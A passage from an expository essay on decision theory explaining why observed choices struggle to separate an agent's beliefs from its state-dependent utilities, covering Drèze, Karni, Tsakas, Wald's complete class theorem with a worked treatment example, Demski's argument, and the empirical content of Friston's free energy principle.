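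She can raise or lower the chance of the middle state, and that chance is the same in both rows. But whatever she does, the last state stays three times as likely as the first. Her choices don't identify this ratio, so the two states can be equally likely in the alternative row.

Influence also has to leave the value of money in each state unchanged. Mr Smith has no influence on the operation, so Drèze's original method cannot recover his belief.

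News can also help compare the value of money across outcomes. In a later paper, Drèze describes a sailor who is about to leave Bermuda for the Azores while a storm builds. He may cross safely, suffer minor damage or lose his mast. Taking on a crew makes dismasting less likely relative to minor damage, but doesn't affect the storm. Tomorrow's forecast will show whether the storm is heading for his route. Suppose the weather office publishes even odds of a good or bad forecast. If the sailor is indifferent between one improvement in his payoffs after a good forecast and another after a bad one, the two must bring him the same gain in expected utility. That links the value of money in a safe crossing to its value in a storm. Choices with and without a crew link its value after minor damage to its value after dismasting.

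The observer needs both the crew and the forecast, and also has to assume that the sailor accepts the office's odds and that having a crew aboard doesn't change what money is worth to him in each state. Drèze himself thought the full condition was unlikely to hold in most situations.

Karni also combines actions with observations, but uses them to find a replacement for Savage's constant acts. His agent ranks contingent plans, such as going on a diet and buying a certain insurance policy if a blood test shows high cholesterol. Some policy might pay exactly enough to leave her equally well off whether or not she has a heart attack. While she holds it, she has no selfish reason to care how a diet changes her risk. She compares diets only by how much bother they are, so her ranking of them stays the same whatever the blood test shows. Karni defines *constant utility bets* by this kind of invariance,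 so an observer can look for them in her choices.

This requires knowing how she ranks whole plans, and such a policy must exist. Drèze doubts that one often exists for life insurance or dangerous jobs, where perhaps no payment can offset the worst outcome. His own method needs only pairs of bets whose difference in utility is the same in every state.

### Imagined lotteries

Karni and David Schmeidler instead ask the agent to rank imagined lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, an approach Baccelli applies to Mr Smith. One lottery might offer an even chance of "$100 and she has survived" or "$0 and she has died", and another an even chance of "$0 and she has survived" or "$200 and she has died". Because each lottery fixes the chance of survival, Mr Smith can set his own belief about it aside. If he is the downhearted husband, he is indifferent between the two, so a dollar is worth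 half as much to him if she dies. His ordinary bets show that the product of probability and utility for a dollar is twice as large for survival as for death. Dividing these products by the utilities gives survival and death equal probabilities, which is what he believes.

Lotteries with the same stated chance of survival are not enough, because an observer could apply the exchange formula to the stated chance as well. Mr Smith also has to compare lotteries with different stated chances, even certain survival with no money against certain death with $100, a choice nobody can offer him. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane got a unique probability from a similar extension, which, according to Tsakas, let the agent compare lotteries in different states. An observer can ask for such comparisons but has to rely on what the agent says.

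### Learning a belief through a second variable

Tsakas's own method uses ordinary bets about a second variable, which he calls a *proxy*. In his example, a man is paralysed with Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks his recovery is. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she puts his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. But she may value money far more if he recovers.

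Suppose he joins a clinical trial that gives him a new drug or a placebo with equal chances, and nobody tells her which. The observer asks her how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and if he doesn't. To elicit the first answer, the observer can offer her bets on drug against placebo that are void unless he recovers. Even if money is worth many times more to her when he recovers, that factor multiplies both her possible gain and her possible loss, so it cancels.

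She answers 80 per cent if he recovers and 40 per cent if he doesn't. Overall the chance of the drug is 50 per cent, so her probability of recovery, r, must satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. The rest of her belief follows:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

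A placebo doesn't change his prospects, so her belief without the trial is the same as her belief given the placebo, which is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10 per cent. Combined with the insurance choice, this implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

The calculation assumes that, once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in whether he took the drug. This would fail if, for instance, the drug had lasting side effects. Tsakas also has to assume that she accepts the 50 per cent figure, that the placebo leaves her belief unchanged, and that she thinks the drug affects recovery. Of these assumptions, her bets can test only whether she thinks the drug affects recovery, and only if the first assumption holds.

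Still, it is much easier to believe that she doesn't care about the drug in itself than that her husband's recovery doesn't affect what money is worth to her. Tsakas compares choosing a proxy to choosing an instrumental variable in econometrics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption with one they can defend. If the trial is unsuitable, the proxy could be whether he carries a gene that affects recovery and that half of all men have, or whether a hopeful prognosis came from an expert or a charlatan. Unlike Drèze's method, a proxy also works for settled facts that the observer cannot ask about directly.

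When the proxy is weak, a small error in the reported probabilities can change r a lot. If the wife had answered 55 and 47 per cent, r would be 0.375. If she had said 49 instead of 47, r would be about 0.17. Few people can report their probabilities to within two percentage points.

### Comparisons that nobody can choose between

Baccelli claimed in 2015 that fully identifying the beliefs of agents who cannot influence the state requires choices they could never face. One of his reasons is that only such choices could show whether utility is state-independent, for example whether Mr Smith finds $50 with his wife alive exactly as good as $50 with his wife dead. Baccelli adds that an agent's attitude to money might vary so much between states that her bets provide no common basis for inferring a belief. She might want more money in some states and less in others, and be cautious in only some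 states of each kind.

The proxy method uses only ordinary bets, but it assumes that the wife finds recovery with the drug as good as recovery with the placebo. That is another comparison across states, and Tsakas accepts that choices cannot confirm it, so Baccelli's argument applies to his method too. The method's advantage is that it needs only a comparison we can often settle by common sense.

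### Agents who hold more than one probability

Baccelli also maintained in 2015 that the problem arises in the same way whether or not the agent has a single probability for each event, but was arguing against that view by 2019. Suppose an agent thinks that the probability of A could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and judges each act by the least favourable probability in that range. She gives A a weight of 0.3 if the act leaves her better off in A than in B, and 0.6 if it leaves her better off in B. Her working probability therefore changes with the act, as it does for Drèze's agent, although she cannot influence the state. The exchange with k = (3, 1) would divide some expected utilities by 1.6 and others by 2.2, which would change her ranking of acts.

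Baccelli's argument assumes that the value of an outcome may depend on the state but not also on which act produced it. If it could depend on both, the exchange formula would apply to each act separately, and the observer would again be unable to separate beliefs from utilities. The probabilities the observer recovers may also reflect more than belief. The range from 0.3 to 0.6 could reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as her view of the evidence. Drèze's agent, who influences the state to suit the act, makes the same choices as an optimist who has no influence and judges every act by the most favourable probability. An observer could therefore recover the set of probabilities exactly and still not know whether the agent can influence the state or is only optimistic.

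Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* proves a more general result for a large family of models of *ambiguity*, in which the agent has no single probability. The main condition is that her uncertainty is full-dimensional, which means roughly that she is unsure of the relative likelihood of any two states. Her choices then identify both her set of probabilities and how differences in utility compare across states. In a narrower class of models, including the one in which the agent judges each act by its least favourable probability, her choices also identify how levels of utility compare across states.

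Mononen illustrates the idea with an extreme pessimist who regards every probability of injury as possible. She buys health insurance until she is as well off injured as healthy, so an observer can infer from the amount she buys which two sums of money are worth the same to her in the two states.

Mononen calls the failure under expected utility a knife-edge case, and it may be one among all possible models of choice. But Baccelli points out that expected utility has a special status as a standard of rationality, and the beliefs and utilities of an agent who meets that standard remain unidentified. If an agent nearly meets it, her beliefs and utilities are hard to measure in practice. For example, if her probabilities for state A range only from 0.49 to 0.51, the rate at which she trades money in A for money in B jumps by about 8 per cent where she is equally well off in both states. An observer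 would have to detect that small jump to learn how her utilities in the two states compare.

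## The complete class theorem and what it leaves open

If an observer already knows how much the agent values each outcome in each state, they can no longer offset a change in the agent's assumed beliefs with a change in its assumed utilities. The agent's choices then constrain its beliefs. A theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s shows how, for agents who see some evidence before they act. It assumes only that an agent never uses a decision rule when another would serve it at least as well in every state and better in some.

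Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who is either healthy or ill. A blood test has three possible readings:

| Reading | Chance if healthy | Chance if ill |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 60% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% |
| Low | 30% | 10% |

Treating a healthy patient costs the doctor a loss of 10, and so does leaving an ill one untreated. A correct decision costs nothing. A decision rule fixes what the doctor does after each reading, and its *risk* in a state is its average loss there. If the doctor treats only after a high reading, the risk is 10 × 0.2 = 2 with a healthy patient and 10 × 0.4 = 4 with an ill one. Three of the eight possible rules are:

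| Rule | Risk if healthy | Risk if ill |
|---|---|---|
| A: never treat | 0 | 10 |
| B: treat after a high reading | 2 | 4 |
| C: treat after a high or medium reading | 7 | 1 |

None of these three rules beats another in both states. The rule of treating only after a medium reading has risks of 5 and 7, so B beats it in both. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A, B and C are admissible, and the medium-only rule is not.

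A rule is *Bayes* for a prior if no rule has a lower average risk when each state's risk is weighted by the state's prior probability. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any rule that is not Bayes, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls a set of rules complete if, for every rule outside the set, some rule in the set improves on it.

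With finitely many states, the theorem is that every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) also gives a converse: if a rule is Bayes for a prior that gives every state positive probability, it is admissible. This is because any rule that improved on it in one state and at least matched it in the others would have a lower average risk under that prior.

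### Reading the prior off a picture

We can plot each rule as a point, with its risk for a healthy patient on the horizontal axis and its risk for an ill one on the vertical axis. The doctor can toss a coin to choose between two rules, which gives a point on the line between them. The pure and mixed rules fill a convex region, the *risk set*. Better rules lie lower and further to the left.

B is a corner on the lower left edge of this region. Any rule that dominated B would lie in the quadrant below and to the left of it. Since B is admissible, the risk set contains no such rule. Two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a straight line, so we can draw a line through B with the quadrant on one side and the risk set on the other. Along this line the quantity

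π × (risk if healthy) + (1 − π) × (risk if ill)

is constant for some π between 0 and 1. Every rule lies on the line or above it, so no rule has a lower average risk than B if the prior probability that the patient is healthy is π.

With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Its coefficients cannot be negative, because the region of would-be improvements extends without limit towards lower risk in every state. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives the prior.

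The slope of the line is −π/(1 − π). From A to B, the edge of the risk set falls by 6 over a horizontal distance of 2, a slope of −3. From B to C, it falls by 3 over a horizontal distance of 5, a slope of −0.6. A line that touches the set at B must have a slope between these two, so π/(1 − π) is between 0.6 and 3, and π is between 0.375 and 0.75. At π = 0.5, for example, the average risks of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 4. None of the other five rules does better than B for any π in this interval.

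The proof depends on allowing the doctor to toss a coin. Treating after a high or a low reading, but not after a medium one, has risks of 5 and 3, and none of the other seven rules dominates it. But it isn't Bayes for any prior, because a fair coin toss between B and C has risks of 4.5 and 2.5, which are lower in both states. If the doctor can't or won't randomize, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chosen rule fits a prior.

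### What the observer can infer

If an observer sees the doctor use B and assumes that the doctor minimizes average risk, the observer can infer that the doctor puts the patient's chance of being healthy somewhere between 37.5 and 75 per cent. The theorem guarantees that at least one prior fits an admissible rule, but more than one may fit. A range of priors fits a rule at a corner of the risk set, such as B, but only one fits a rule between corners. For example, if the doctor tosses a coin between B and C, the only prior that fits is 37.5 per cent.

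The interval depends on the losses. Suppose the doctor regards needless treatment as twice as bad as the observer assumed. The risks of A, B and C become (0, 10), (4, 4) and (14, 1), and B is now Bayes for priors between about 0.231 and 0.6. The same behaviour is now consistent with the doctor giving the patient a 30 per cent chance of being healthy, but no longer with a 70 per cent chance.

The observer also cannot use admissibility to find out which losses are correct, because doubling every loss in one state does not change which rules do better in that state. The exchange formula applies here too, and the theorem gives a prior for whatever losses the observer assumes.

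The observer also has to know what the doctor believes about the test. If the doctor agrees with the table about medium readings but thinks a high reading is nine times, rather than three times, as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one, B is Bayes for priors from 0.375 to 0.9.

The theorem supplies no prior for a doctor who treats only after medium readings. The doctor may be making a mistake, or medium readings may be a sign of another disease that the same treatment cures, in which case the observer has the wrong states or losses. The failure to find a prior shows that something in the description is wrong, but doesn't identify which part.

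### Infinitely many states

There can be infinitely many states instead of just "healthy" and "ill". When someone estimates a coin's chance of heads, every number from 0 to 1 is a possible state. Suppose she sees one toss and her loss is the square of her error. Skibinsky and Rukhin's *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* gives formulae that recover moments of the prior (the averages of powers of the unknown chance) from estimates of this kind. If she estimates 1/3 after tails and 2/3 after heads, her prior must have a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. A prior spread evenly from 0 to 1 fits, but so does one that gives equal probability to just two chances of heads, about 0.21 and about 0.79. More tosses would fix more moments, but any finite number of tosses leaves many priors possible.

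Now suppose she sees two tosses and reports the proportion of heads, which can be 0, 1/2 or 1. This rule is admissible, but it fits her prior only if she is certain that the coin always lands on the same side. An estimate of exactly 0 after two tails is best only if she has ruled out every coin that could land either way, and the same goes for an estimate of 1 after two heads. Under such a prior, getting one head and one tail has probability zero, so any report after that result is equally good, even an impossible proportion such as 1.5.

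*A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* (Brown, 1981) deals with cases like this. It covers most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations, even if there are infinitely many states. The construction proceeds in steps, each finding the Bayes rules for a modified version of the problem. In the coin example, the second step concerns only the mixed result, and a second prior, say one spread evenly from 0 to 1, gives the estimate of 1/2. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, the steps produce exactly the admissible rules.

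Reading these priors as her beliefs would be a mistake, because many people estimate a chance by the observed proportion without being certain beforehand that the coin has two heads or two tails.

If both the states and the observations are unlimited, there may be no prior under which an admissible rule is Bayes. Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and someone reports the reading x. If she had squared-error loss and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, she would report xK/(K + 1) instead. For a reading of 10, that is 5 if K = 1 and 9.99 if K = 999. The report approaches 10 as K grows but never reaches it. According to Duanmu and Roy, reporting x is admissible and is a limit of Bayes rules, but is not itself Bayes.

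Wald had already widened his definition to include rules whose average risk comes arbitrarily close to the best possible under a sequence of priors. Later statisticians allowed a "prior" that spreads weight evenly over the whole number line, so that its total is infinite. Duanmu and Roy keep the total at 1 but use a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Each of these changes repairs the mathematics, but the rule may then correspond to no belief in the ordinary sense. In practice, an observer with a finite record of slightly rounded reports could not distinguish such a rule from one based on a very wide prior.

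Limits of Bayes rules need not be admissible either. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, recounts how Charles Stein shocked statisticians in 1956 by proving that reporting the readings is inadmissible for three or more quantities at once. A rule that Stein published with Willard James in 1961 multiplies every reading by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared readings. For example, it shrinks readings of 1, 2 and 2 by a ninth each. This shrinking lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. So someone who reports three unrelated readings unchanged could do better on expected total error, even though reporting them unchanged hardly seems irrational.

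### Priors that the agent never had

Wald was interested in Bayes rules mainly because they helped to characterize the good rules. He did not assume that people who use admissible rules have priors in mind, and he wrote that in many statistical problems "the existence of an a priori distribution cannot be postulated".

Wald thought it generally reasonable to choose the *minimax* rule, the one whose largest risk is smallest, when no prior is available. But he proved that under general conditions a minimax rule is Bayes for some prior. In the original example, the minimax doctor always treats after a high reading and treats after a medium reading with probability one quarter, which gives a risk of 3.25 in both states. This rule is Bayes only for a prior that gives the patient a 37.5 per cent chance of being healthy, so the observer would attribute that precise belief to a doctor who has refused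 to form one.

Changing the losses could reveal the mistake, though watching more patients would not. Suppose a milder version of the treatment halves the loss from needless treatment. The minimax doctor now treats after about 55 per cent of medium readings, which fits only a prior of about 0.545. The doctor would seem to have become more confident that the patient is healthy because the drug improved. A doctor whose prior really was 0.375 would start treating everyone.

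### A loss made to fit the behaviour

It is much easier to make behaviour optimal by choosing the loss afterwards. For the doctor who treats only after medium readings, the loss could be 0 whenever the doctor follows this rule and 1 otherwise. The rule then has zero risk for both healthy and ill patients, so it is Bayes for every prior. The same construction works for any rule and any agent, including a thermostat or a falling stone.

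Wald's theorem takes the losses as fixed before anyone observes the behaviour, and for those losses some behaviour fits no prior. Of the doctor's eight deterministic rules, four are inadmissible, and each of the other four fits some priors but not others. If the loss is instead chosen to fit the behaviour, any behaviour can be fitted with any prior, so a successful fit provides no evidence.

An observer who leaves the losses unspecified can still use the theorem to rule out some behaviour by restricting what the losses may depend on. Suppose the losses may depend on the patient's health and the treatment but not on the reading itself. As the reading goes from low to medium to high, the probability of illness rises and the expected advantage of treatment moves in only one direction, so it cannot be positive for medium readings and negative for both of the others. Treating only after medium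 readings is then irrational for any losses and any prior that leaves both states possible, unless the doctor is indifferent after every reading. Treating only after low readings can still be rational if the treatment harms the ill and helps the healthy.

### Demski's argument for Bayesian reasoning

Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, instead uses the theorem as a reason to be Bayesian. He prefers it to arguments from sure betting losses, like de Finetti's, which justify constraints on real decisions by what would happen in hypothetical games with money. The complete class argument points to a better rule for the decision the agent actually faces, so one can show that the agent is irrational by helping it rather than exploiting it. Savage (1972) had seen a similar connection, writing in the later edition of *Foundations of Statistics* that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably"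 to personal probabilities.

For an agent with fixed losses and finitely many states, the argument is sound. If no prior fits her rule, there is another rule she has no reason to refuse. But Demski recognizes that a foundation for probability should not assume probabilities, and the theorem assumes the probabilities of each reading.

His solution is to make the reading part of the state, so that "ill with a high reading" and "ill with a low reading" are two different states and no chances are needed. But all eight rules in the doctor's problem then become admissible, because changing the decision after any reading makes things worse in one of the new states. For example, treating only after medium readings now fits a prior under which medium readings usually mean illness and the others usually mean health. Without some assumption about how evidence relates to the states, the theorem no longer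 rules out anything the doctor might do.

Demski also wants to avoid assuming numerical losses or probabilities for the coin that mixes the rules. He includes the coin's results in the state as well and derives the losses from preferences within each state, but he only sketches this part of the argument.

The post originally claimed that every admissible rule is optimal under some prior that gives no outcome zero probability. A commenter pointed out that, under squared-error loss, always forecasting a zero probability of heads is admissible, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. Yet this rule is optimal only under a prior that gives heads zero probability. Demski conceded the gap in the proof but thought the claim might still hold with finitely many actions.

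More importantly, Demski observes that the proof never uses the agent's uncertainty. The two states could instead be two groups of people, and the risks could be the harm that a health policy does to each. The geometry is unchanged, and policy B is the best compromise if the healthy group has a weight between 0.375 and 0.75, but the weight is now the importance of that group's interests relative to the other's. Demski compares this result with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about collective decisions. An observer who computes a "prior" from a rule may therefore have found only what Demski elsewhere calls a "caring measure".

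Another commenter noted that a bargain can maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities even if nobody used the weights to reach it, and that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed.

### Are priors and utilities isomorphic?

People discussing the theorem online sometimes make a stronger claim, that priors and utilities are "isomorphic", so either can replace the other. This claim usually comes up in connection with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston himself uses the theorem more cautiously. In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) acknowledge that it does not specify the form of the generative model.

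Wald's theorem takes the losses as given and finds a prior over states. It does not convert the losses into probabilities. A common but separate formula does turn utilities into probabilities, by making the probability of each outcome proportional to e^U, where U is the outcome's utility. If an apple has utility 3 and an orange has utility 1, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

The conversion also fails to preserve what matters for choice. Doubling both utilities changes only their unit, yet it moves the probabilities to about 0.98 and 0.02. Someone who prefers apples and maximizes expected utility takes an apple every time, not 88 per cent of the time.

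By the exchange formula, a change of prior can offset a multiplier on each state's losses, but not a change in how outcomes compare within a state. Suppose one doctor wants only ill patients treated and another wants no patients treated. The first would choose like the second after every reading that left some doubt only if her prior made illness very unlikely. Even then, the two would choose differently if a test showed beyond doubt that a patient was ill.

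## Whether the free energy principle has empirical content

Friston's theory deliberately merges priors and losses, which Wald's theorem keeps separate. In *active inference*, the agent has a generative model, a joint probability distribution over its observations and their hidden causes, and the outcomes it wants are the ones that this model makes likely. It acts to make its expectations come true. On this account, a thirsty man expects to be drinking soon, and he reaches for the glass to fulfil that expectation.

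Active inference is part of the *free energy principle*, which Friston and others put forward in 2006 as a theory of the brain and have since extended to many other living and physical systems. Critics suspect that a principle this broad rules nothing out. If they are right, an observer who applies it to an agent's behaviour learns nothing about the agent's beliefs or values, because any other behaviour would have fitted the principle too.

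### Surprisal and free energy

The *surprisal* of an observation o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's generative model assigns to o. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of about 3. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent need not feel any surprise.

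To compute P(o), an agent has to add up the probabilities of all the ways in which hidden states could have produced o, and there may be far too many. *Variational free energy* is easier to compute. If Q is the agent's current belief about the hidden state s, its free energy is

F = E_Q[−ln P(o, s)] − H(Q) = D(Q ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o).

E_Q is an average weighted by Q, and H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how spread out the belief is. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measures how far Q is from the belief given by Bayes' rule. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace the use of free energy in models of perception to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network from 1995.

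Suppose the woman with the umbrella puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and then sees a dark sky, which in her model comes before 90 per cent of rainy days and 15 per cent of dry ones. A dark sky therefore has a probability of 0.6 in her model and a surprisal of 0.51. If she ignores the sky and keeps her old belief, her free energy is 0.82. If she follows Bayes' rule and raises the chance of rain to 90 per cent, her free energy falls to the surprisal, 0.51. No other belief would lower it further, so she can reduce it only by acting to change what she observes.

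Agents can be expected to keep surprisal low because they survive only within a small range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, assume that the share of time an agent spends in each sensory state matches that state's probability. The agent's long-run average surprisal then equals the entropy of its sensory states, which is low if the agent keeps to a few of them.

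### An agent that expects to do what is best

The ordinary theory of sequential decisions starts with a reward function and a transition law and computes the best policy π from them. Friston and colleagues take that policy and turn it into a belief. They give the agent a prior about how its situation will change:

P(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s, π(s)).

The agent therefore expects each next situation with the probability that situation would have under the best policy. At each step it infers its current situation from its observations, uses the prior to predict the next one, and picks the action most likely to bring about the sensations it predicts. It needs to know what its movements feel like, but not how they change the world.

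For example, if the best policy is to carry the umbrella on dark mornings, the woman expects to leave with it on those mornings. Leaving without it would surprise her, so she picks it up. An observer would see the same actions from a woman who weighed the consequences.

Friston and colleagues claim that an agent who maximizes reward and an agent with the prior always act alike. This is true if every action has a certain result, but it can fail if results depend on chance. Suppose the best policy is a gamble that leads to an outcome worth 1 with 60 per cent probability and to an outcome worth 2 otherwise, and the only other action leads to the outcome worth 1 for certain. The gamble is worth 1.4 on average, so the agent who maximizes reward takes it. The agent with the prior predicts that the outcome worth 1 is more likely. If its senses are slightly unreliable, then under the rule in the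 2012 paper it chooses the action with the certain result, because that action best fits its prediction.

This agent doesn't represent the reward function, but someone needed that function to compute π. In a second version of the scheme, the agent has only a prior about where it will end up, and it infers how to get there. Friston and colleagues demonstrate this with the mountain car, a standard control theory problem in which a car must park on a hillside but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The simulated car has 1,024 combinations of position and velocity and five levels of acceleration. It "believes" that it will end up at rest at its goal. The laws of motion allow this only if the car first drives up the opposite slope to gather speed, so it infers that it will do so.

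### Whether the merger settles anything

Friston and colleagues recognize that different explanations can fit the same behaviour. They write that the pair of prior and cost function that fits a decision rule is "not necessarily unique", and they suggest that replacing costs with priors resolves the duality between the two "in one sense".

A woman might take her umbrella because she believes rain is likely or because she dreads it. If her prior covers only her own outcomes, both explanations yield the same prior, in which she ends up dry and carrying an umbrella. If it also covers the weather, a prior with a 60 per cent chance of rain and one with a 20 per cent chance both fit what she does, and an observer still can't choose between them. Neither prior includes how much she minds getting soaked, so the observer can't use either to predict what she will do when a trusted forecast puts the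 chance of rain at 30 per cent.

Moving the cost into the prior is therefore a normalization. It describes every agent with one function instead of two, much as Savage's convention gives every agent a utility that ignores the state. This normalization is harmless if one only wants to reproduce the behaviour, but it discards what an observer would need to predict how the woman would behave if her information changed, or to tell whether she is mistaken about the weather.

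Friston and colleagues object that reward functions are circular, because optimal behaviour is defined as maximizing value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. The same objection applies to their priors, since the agent does what it expects to do and the observer infers those expectations from what it does. They reply that learning and evolution shape priors over longer periods. This breaks the circle only for an observer who can study these processes separately, for instance by controlling what an animal learns. An economist who could watch someone's tastes develop would have the same advantage.

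### Priors that no value function can match

Friston and colleagues also claim that priors can specify behaviour that value functions cannot. Any motion through a space of states splits into a part that follows the slope of some function and a part that circulates. They argue that a value function can specify only the part that follows the slope, and that walking and writing involve a lot of circulation.

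A small example shows where this is right. A night guard walks round three rooms, from A to B to C and back to A, although he could just as easily go the other way from each room. Suppose his reward depends only on which room he is in, as in the 2012 paper, and let V be the value of being in a room. If he strictly prefers going from A to B over going from A to C, then V(B) > V(C). By the same reasoning, V(C) > V(A) and V(A) > V(B). These three inequalities contradict each other, so no value function makes his route strictly the best.

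The claim fails if the reward can depend on the step as well as the room. If the guard gets a reward of 1 for each step in his usual direction and 0 for any other, with a discount factor of 0.9, then every room has a value of 10 and the value function is flat. But a step in the usual direction is worth 1 + 9 = 10, while turning back is worth only 9. Loops can also arise when rewards depend only on the state, if the agent can't move freely. The mountain car, for example, swings away from its goal and back, and engineers routinely compute such paths from cost functions.

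Friston, Da Costa and colleagues later described both parts of the motion with a single function, surprisal, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022). The first part descends the slope of surprisal, and the circulating part moves along its contours. But surprisal does not determine the direction of the circulation. The guard spends a third of his time in each room whichever way he walks, so someone who knows only those shares can't tell which way he is walking.

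### Preferences written as probabilities

Later models of active inference keep an agent's beliefs about the world apart from its preferences, but express both as probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent with an optimistic bias, who gives a higher probability to the sensations it prefers. It scores each plan of action by its *expected free energy*:

G(plan) = D(Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o)) + E_Q[H(P(o | s))].

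The first term, risk, is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the hidden state. The probability of each plan is proportional to exp(−γG), where the *precision* γ determines how strongly the agent favours plans with lower G.

In the simplest case, outcomes are certain and the agent has nothing to learn. G is then −ln P(o), so the probability of each choice is proportional to P(o) raised to the power γ, the precision. Suppose an agent can have an apple or an orange, and its preferences are 0.75 for the apple and 0.25 for the orange. At a precision of 1, the odds are 3 to 1, and the agent takes the apple 75 per cent of the time. An agent with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 and a precision of 0.5 also takes the apple 75 per cent of the time, because the square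 root of 9 is 3. The second agent likes apples more but chooses more erratically, and no number of choices between apples and oranges will distinguish it from the first.

Gambles can separate the two, but only if the observer knows how the agent thinks about chance. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain apple and a gamble that gives an apple or an orange with equal probability. The agent may think of the gamble as a bag that already holds one of the fruits, in which case the hidden state is which fruit is inside. Or it may think of the gamble as a machine in a single known state that delivers fruit at random. The table gives the choice probabilities that follow from the formula.

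| Choice | Preferences (0.75, 0.25), precision 1 | Preferences (0.9, 0.1), precision 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple rather than orange | 75% | 75% |
| Bag rather than certain apple | 54% | 45% |
| Machine rather than certain apple | 37% | 37% |

The bag is more attractive than the machine because the agent learns which fruit the bag contained, which lowers its expected free energy. This benefit doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, so it counts for more when precision is high, and the two agents therefore choose differently. An observer who doesn't know whether the agent has a bag or a machine in mind must infer that from the same choices as well.

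The first agent prefers apples by 3 to 1 but takes the bag more often than a certain apple, which would be odd in someone who maximizes expected utility. Gottwald and Braun trace this sort of behaviour to the theory's designers choosing to make the agent match a desired distribution rather than seek desired outcomes. They also discuss a version of active inference that multiplies the probability of each outcome by its desirability, in which the first agent takes either gamble 40 per cent of the time. They conclude that the way preferences enter the model does not follow from first principles, and in their simulations the different proposals lead to very different behaviour.

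They contrast the free energy principle with economics, where economists usually restrict utility functions so that choices can identify them if the agent satisfies certain axioms. Without such restrictions, a utility that is only the logarithm of a probability can explain any behaviour.

In practice, modellers impose the missing restriction themselves. Poschl (2026), in *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, sets the preference scores of his baseline models at 5 for a reward, −5 for a loss and 0 for neither, and then estimates precision. In the fruit example, an observer who did the same would find a single precision for each agent. Doubling the scores would halve the estimated precision and leave the predicted choices between certain outcomes unchanged.

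### Beliefs that cannot be false

The models covered so far describe particular agents doing particular tasks. The free energy principle is more general, and it attributes "beliefs" in a correspondingly weaker sense. Friston and colleagues start their 2022 paper by dividing the world into the internal states of a system, the external states and a boundary between them, which they call a *Markov blanket*. Given the states of the boundary, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. For any course of events at the boundary, there is a most likely course of internal states and a probability distribution over external states. They pair the two and say that the internal states encode a belief about the external states.

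Under the free energy principle, a thermostat counts as having beliefs. Each amount of bend in its metal strip corresponds to a probability distribution over room temperatures, such as one concentrated between 17 and 19 degrees, and we may call that distribution the thermostat's belief about the room. Friston and colleagues accept this case, though they attribute only a weak sort of sentience to the thermostat.

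Beliefs of this kind can't be mistaken, because the definition sets them equal to the actual probabilities of external events given what happened at the boundary. If the thermostat's strip warps with age, the same bend goes with a different temperature, and the definition assigns the thermostat a different belief rather than a false one. If a woman puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when everything she has seen makes it 20 per cent, the definition assigns her a belief of 20 per cent, so it can't represent her error. To attribute false beliefs, one needs a generative model that belongs to the agent and may differ from how the world works, and the principle alone doesn't supply one.

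### How a condition dropped out of the theorem

Supporters of the principle often appeal to the complete class theorem, but their statements of it have become looser over time. In 2012 Friston and colleagues included its main condition, admissibility, and said that every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. Isomura and colleagues include the condition in one passage but omit it in others, where they write that any neural network that minimizes a cost function performs Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. *Path integrals* omits the condition and applies the theorem to any pair of behaviours and preferences.

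That last version is false if the agent's understanding of the evidence is held fixed. The doctor who treats patients only after a medium reading is a counterexample. The claim becomes true if "priors" may include beliefs about what each reading means, but then for every rule the doctor could follow there is some prior that fits it, so we learn nothing about the doctor by finding one.

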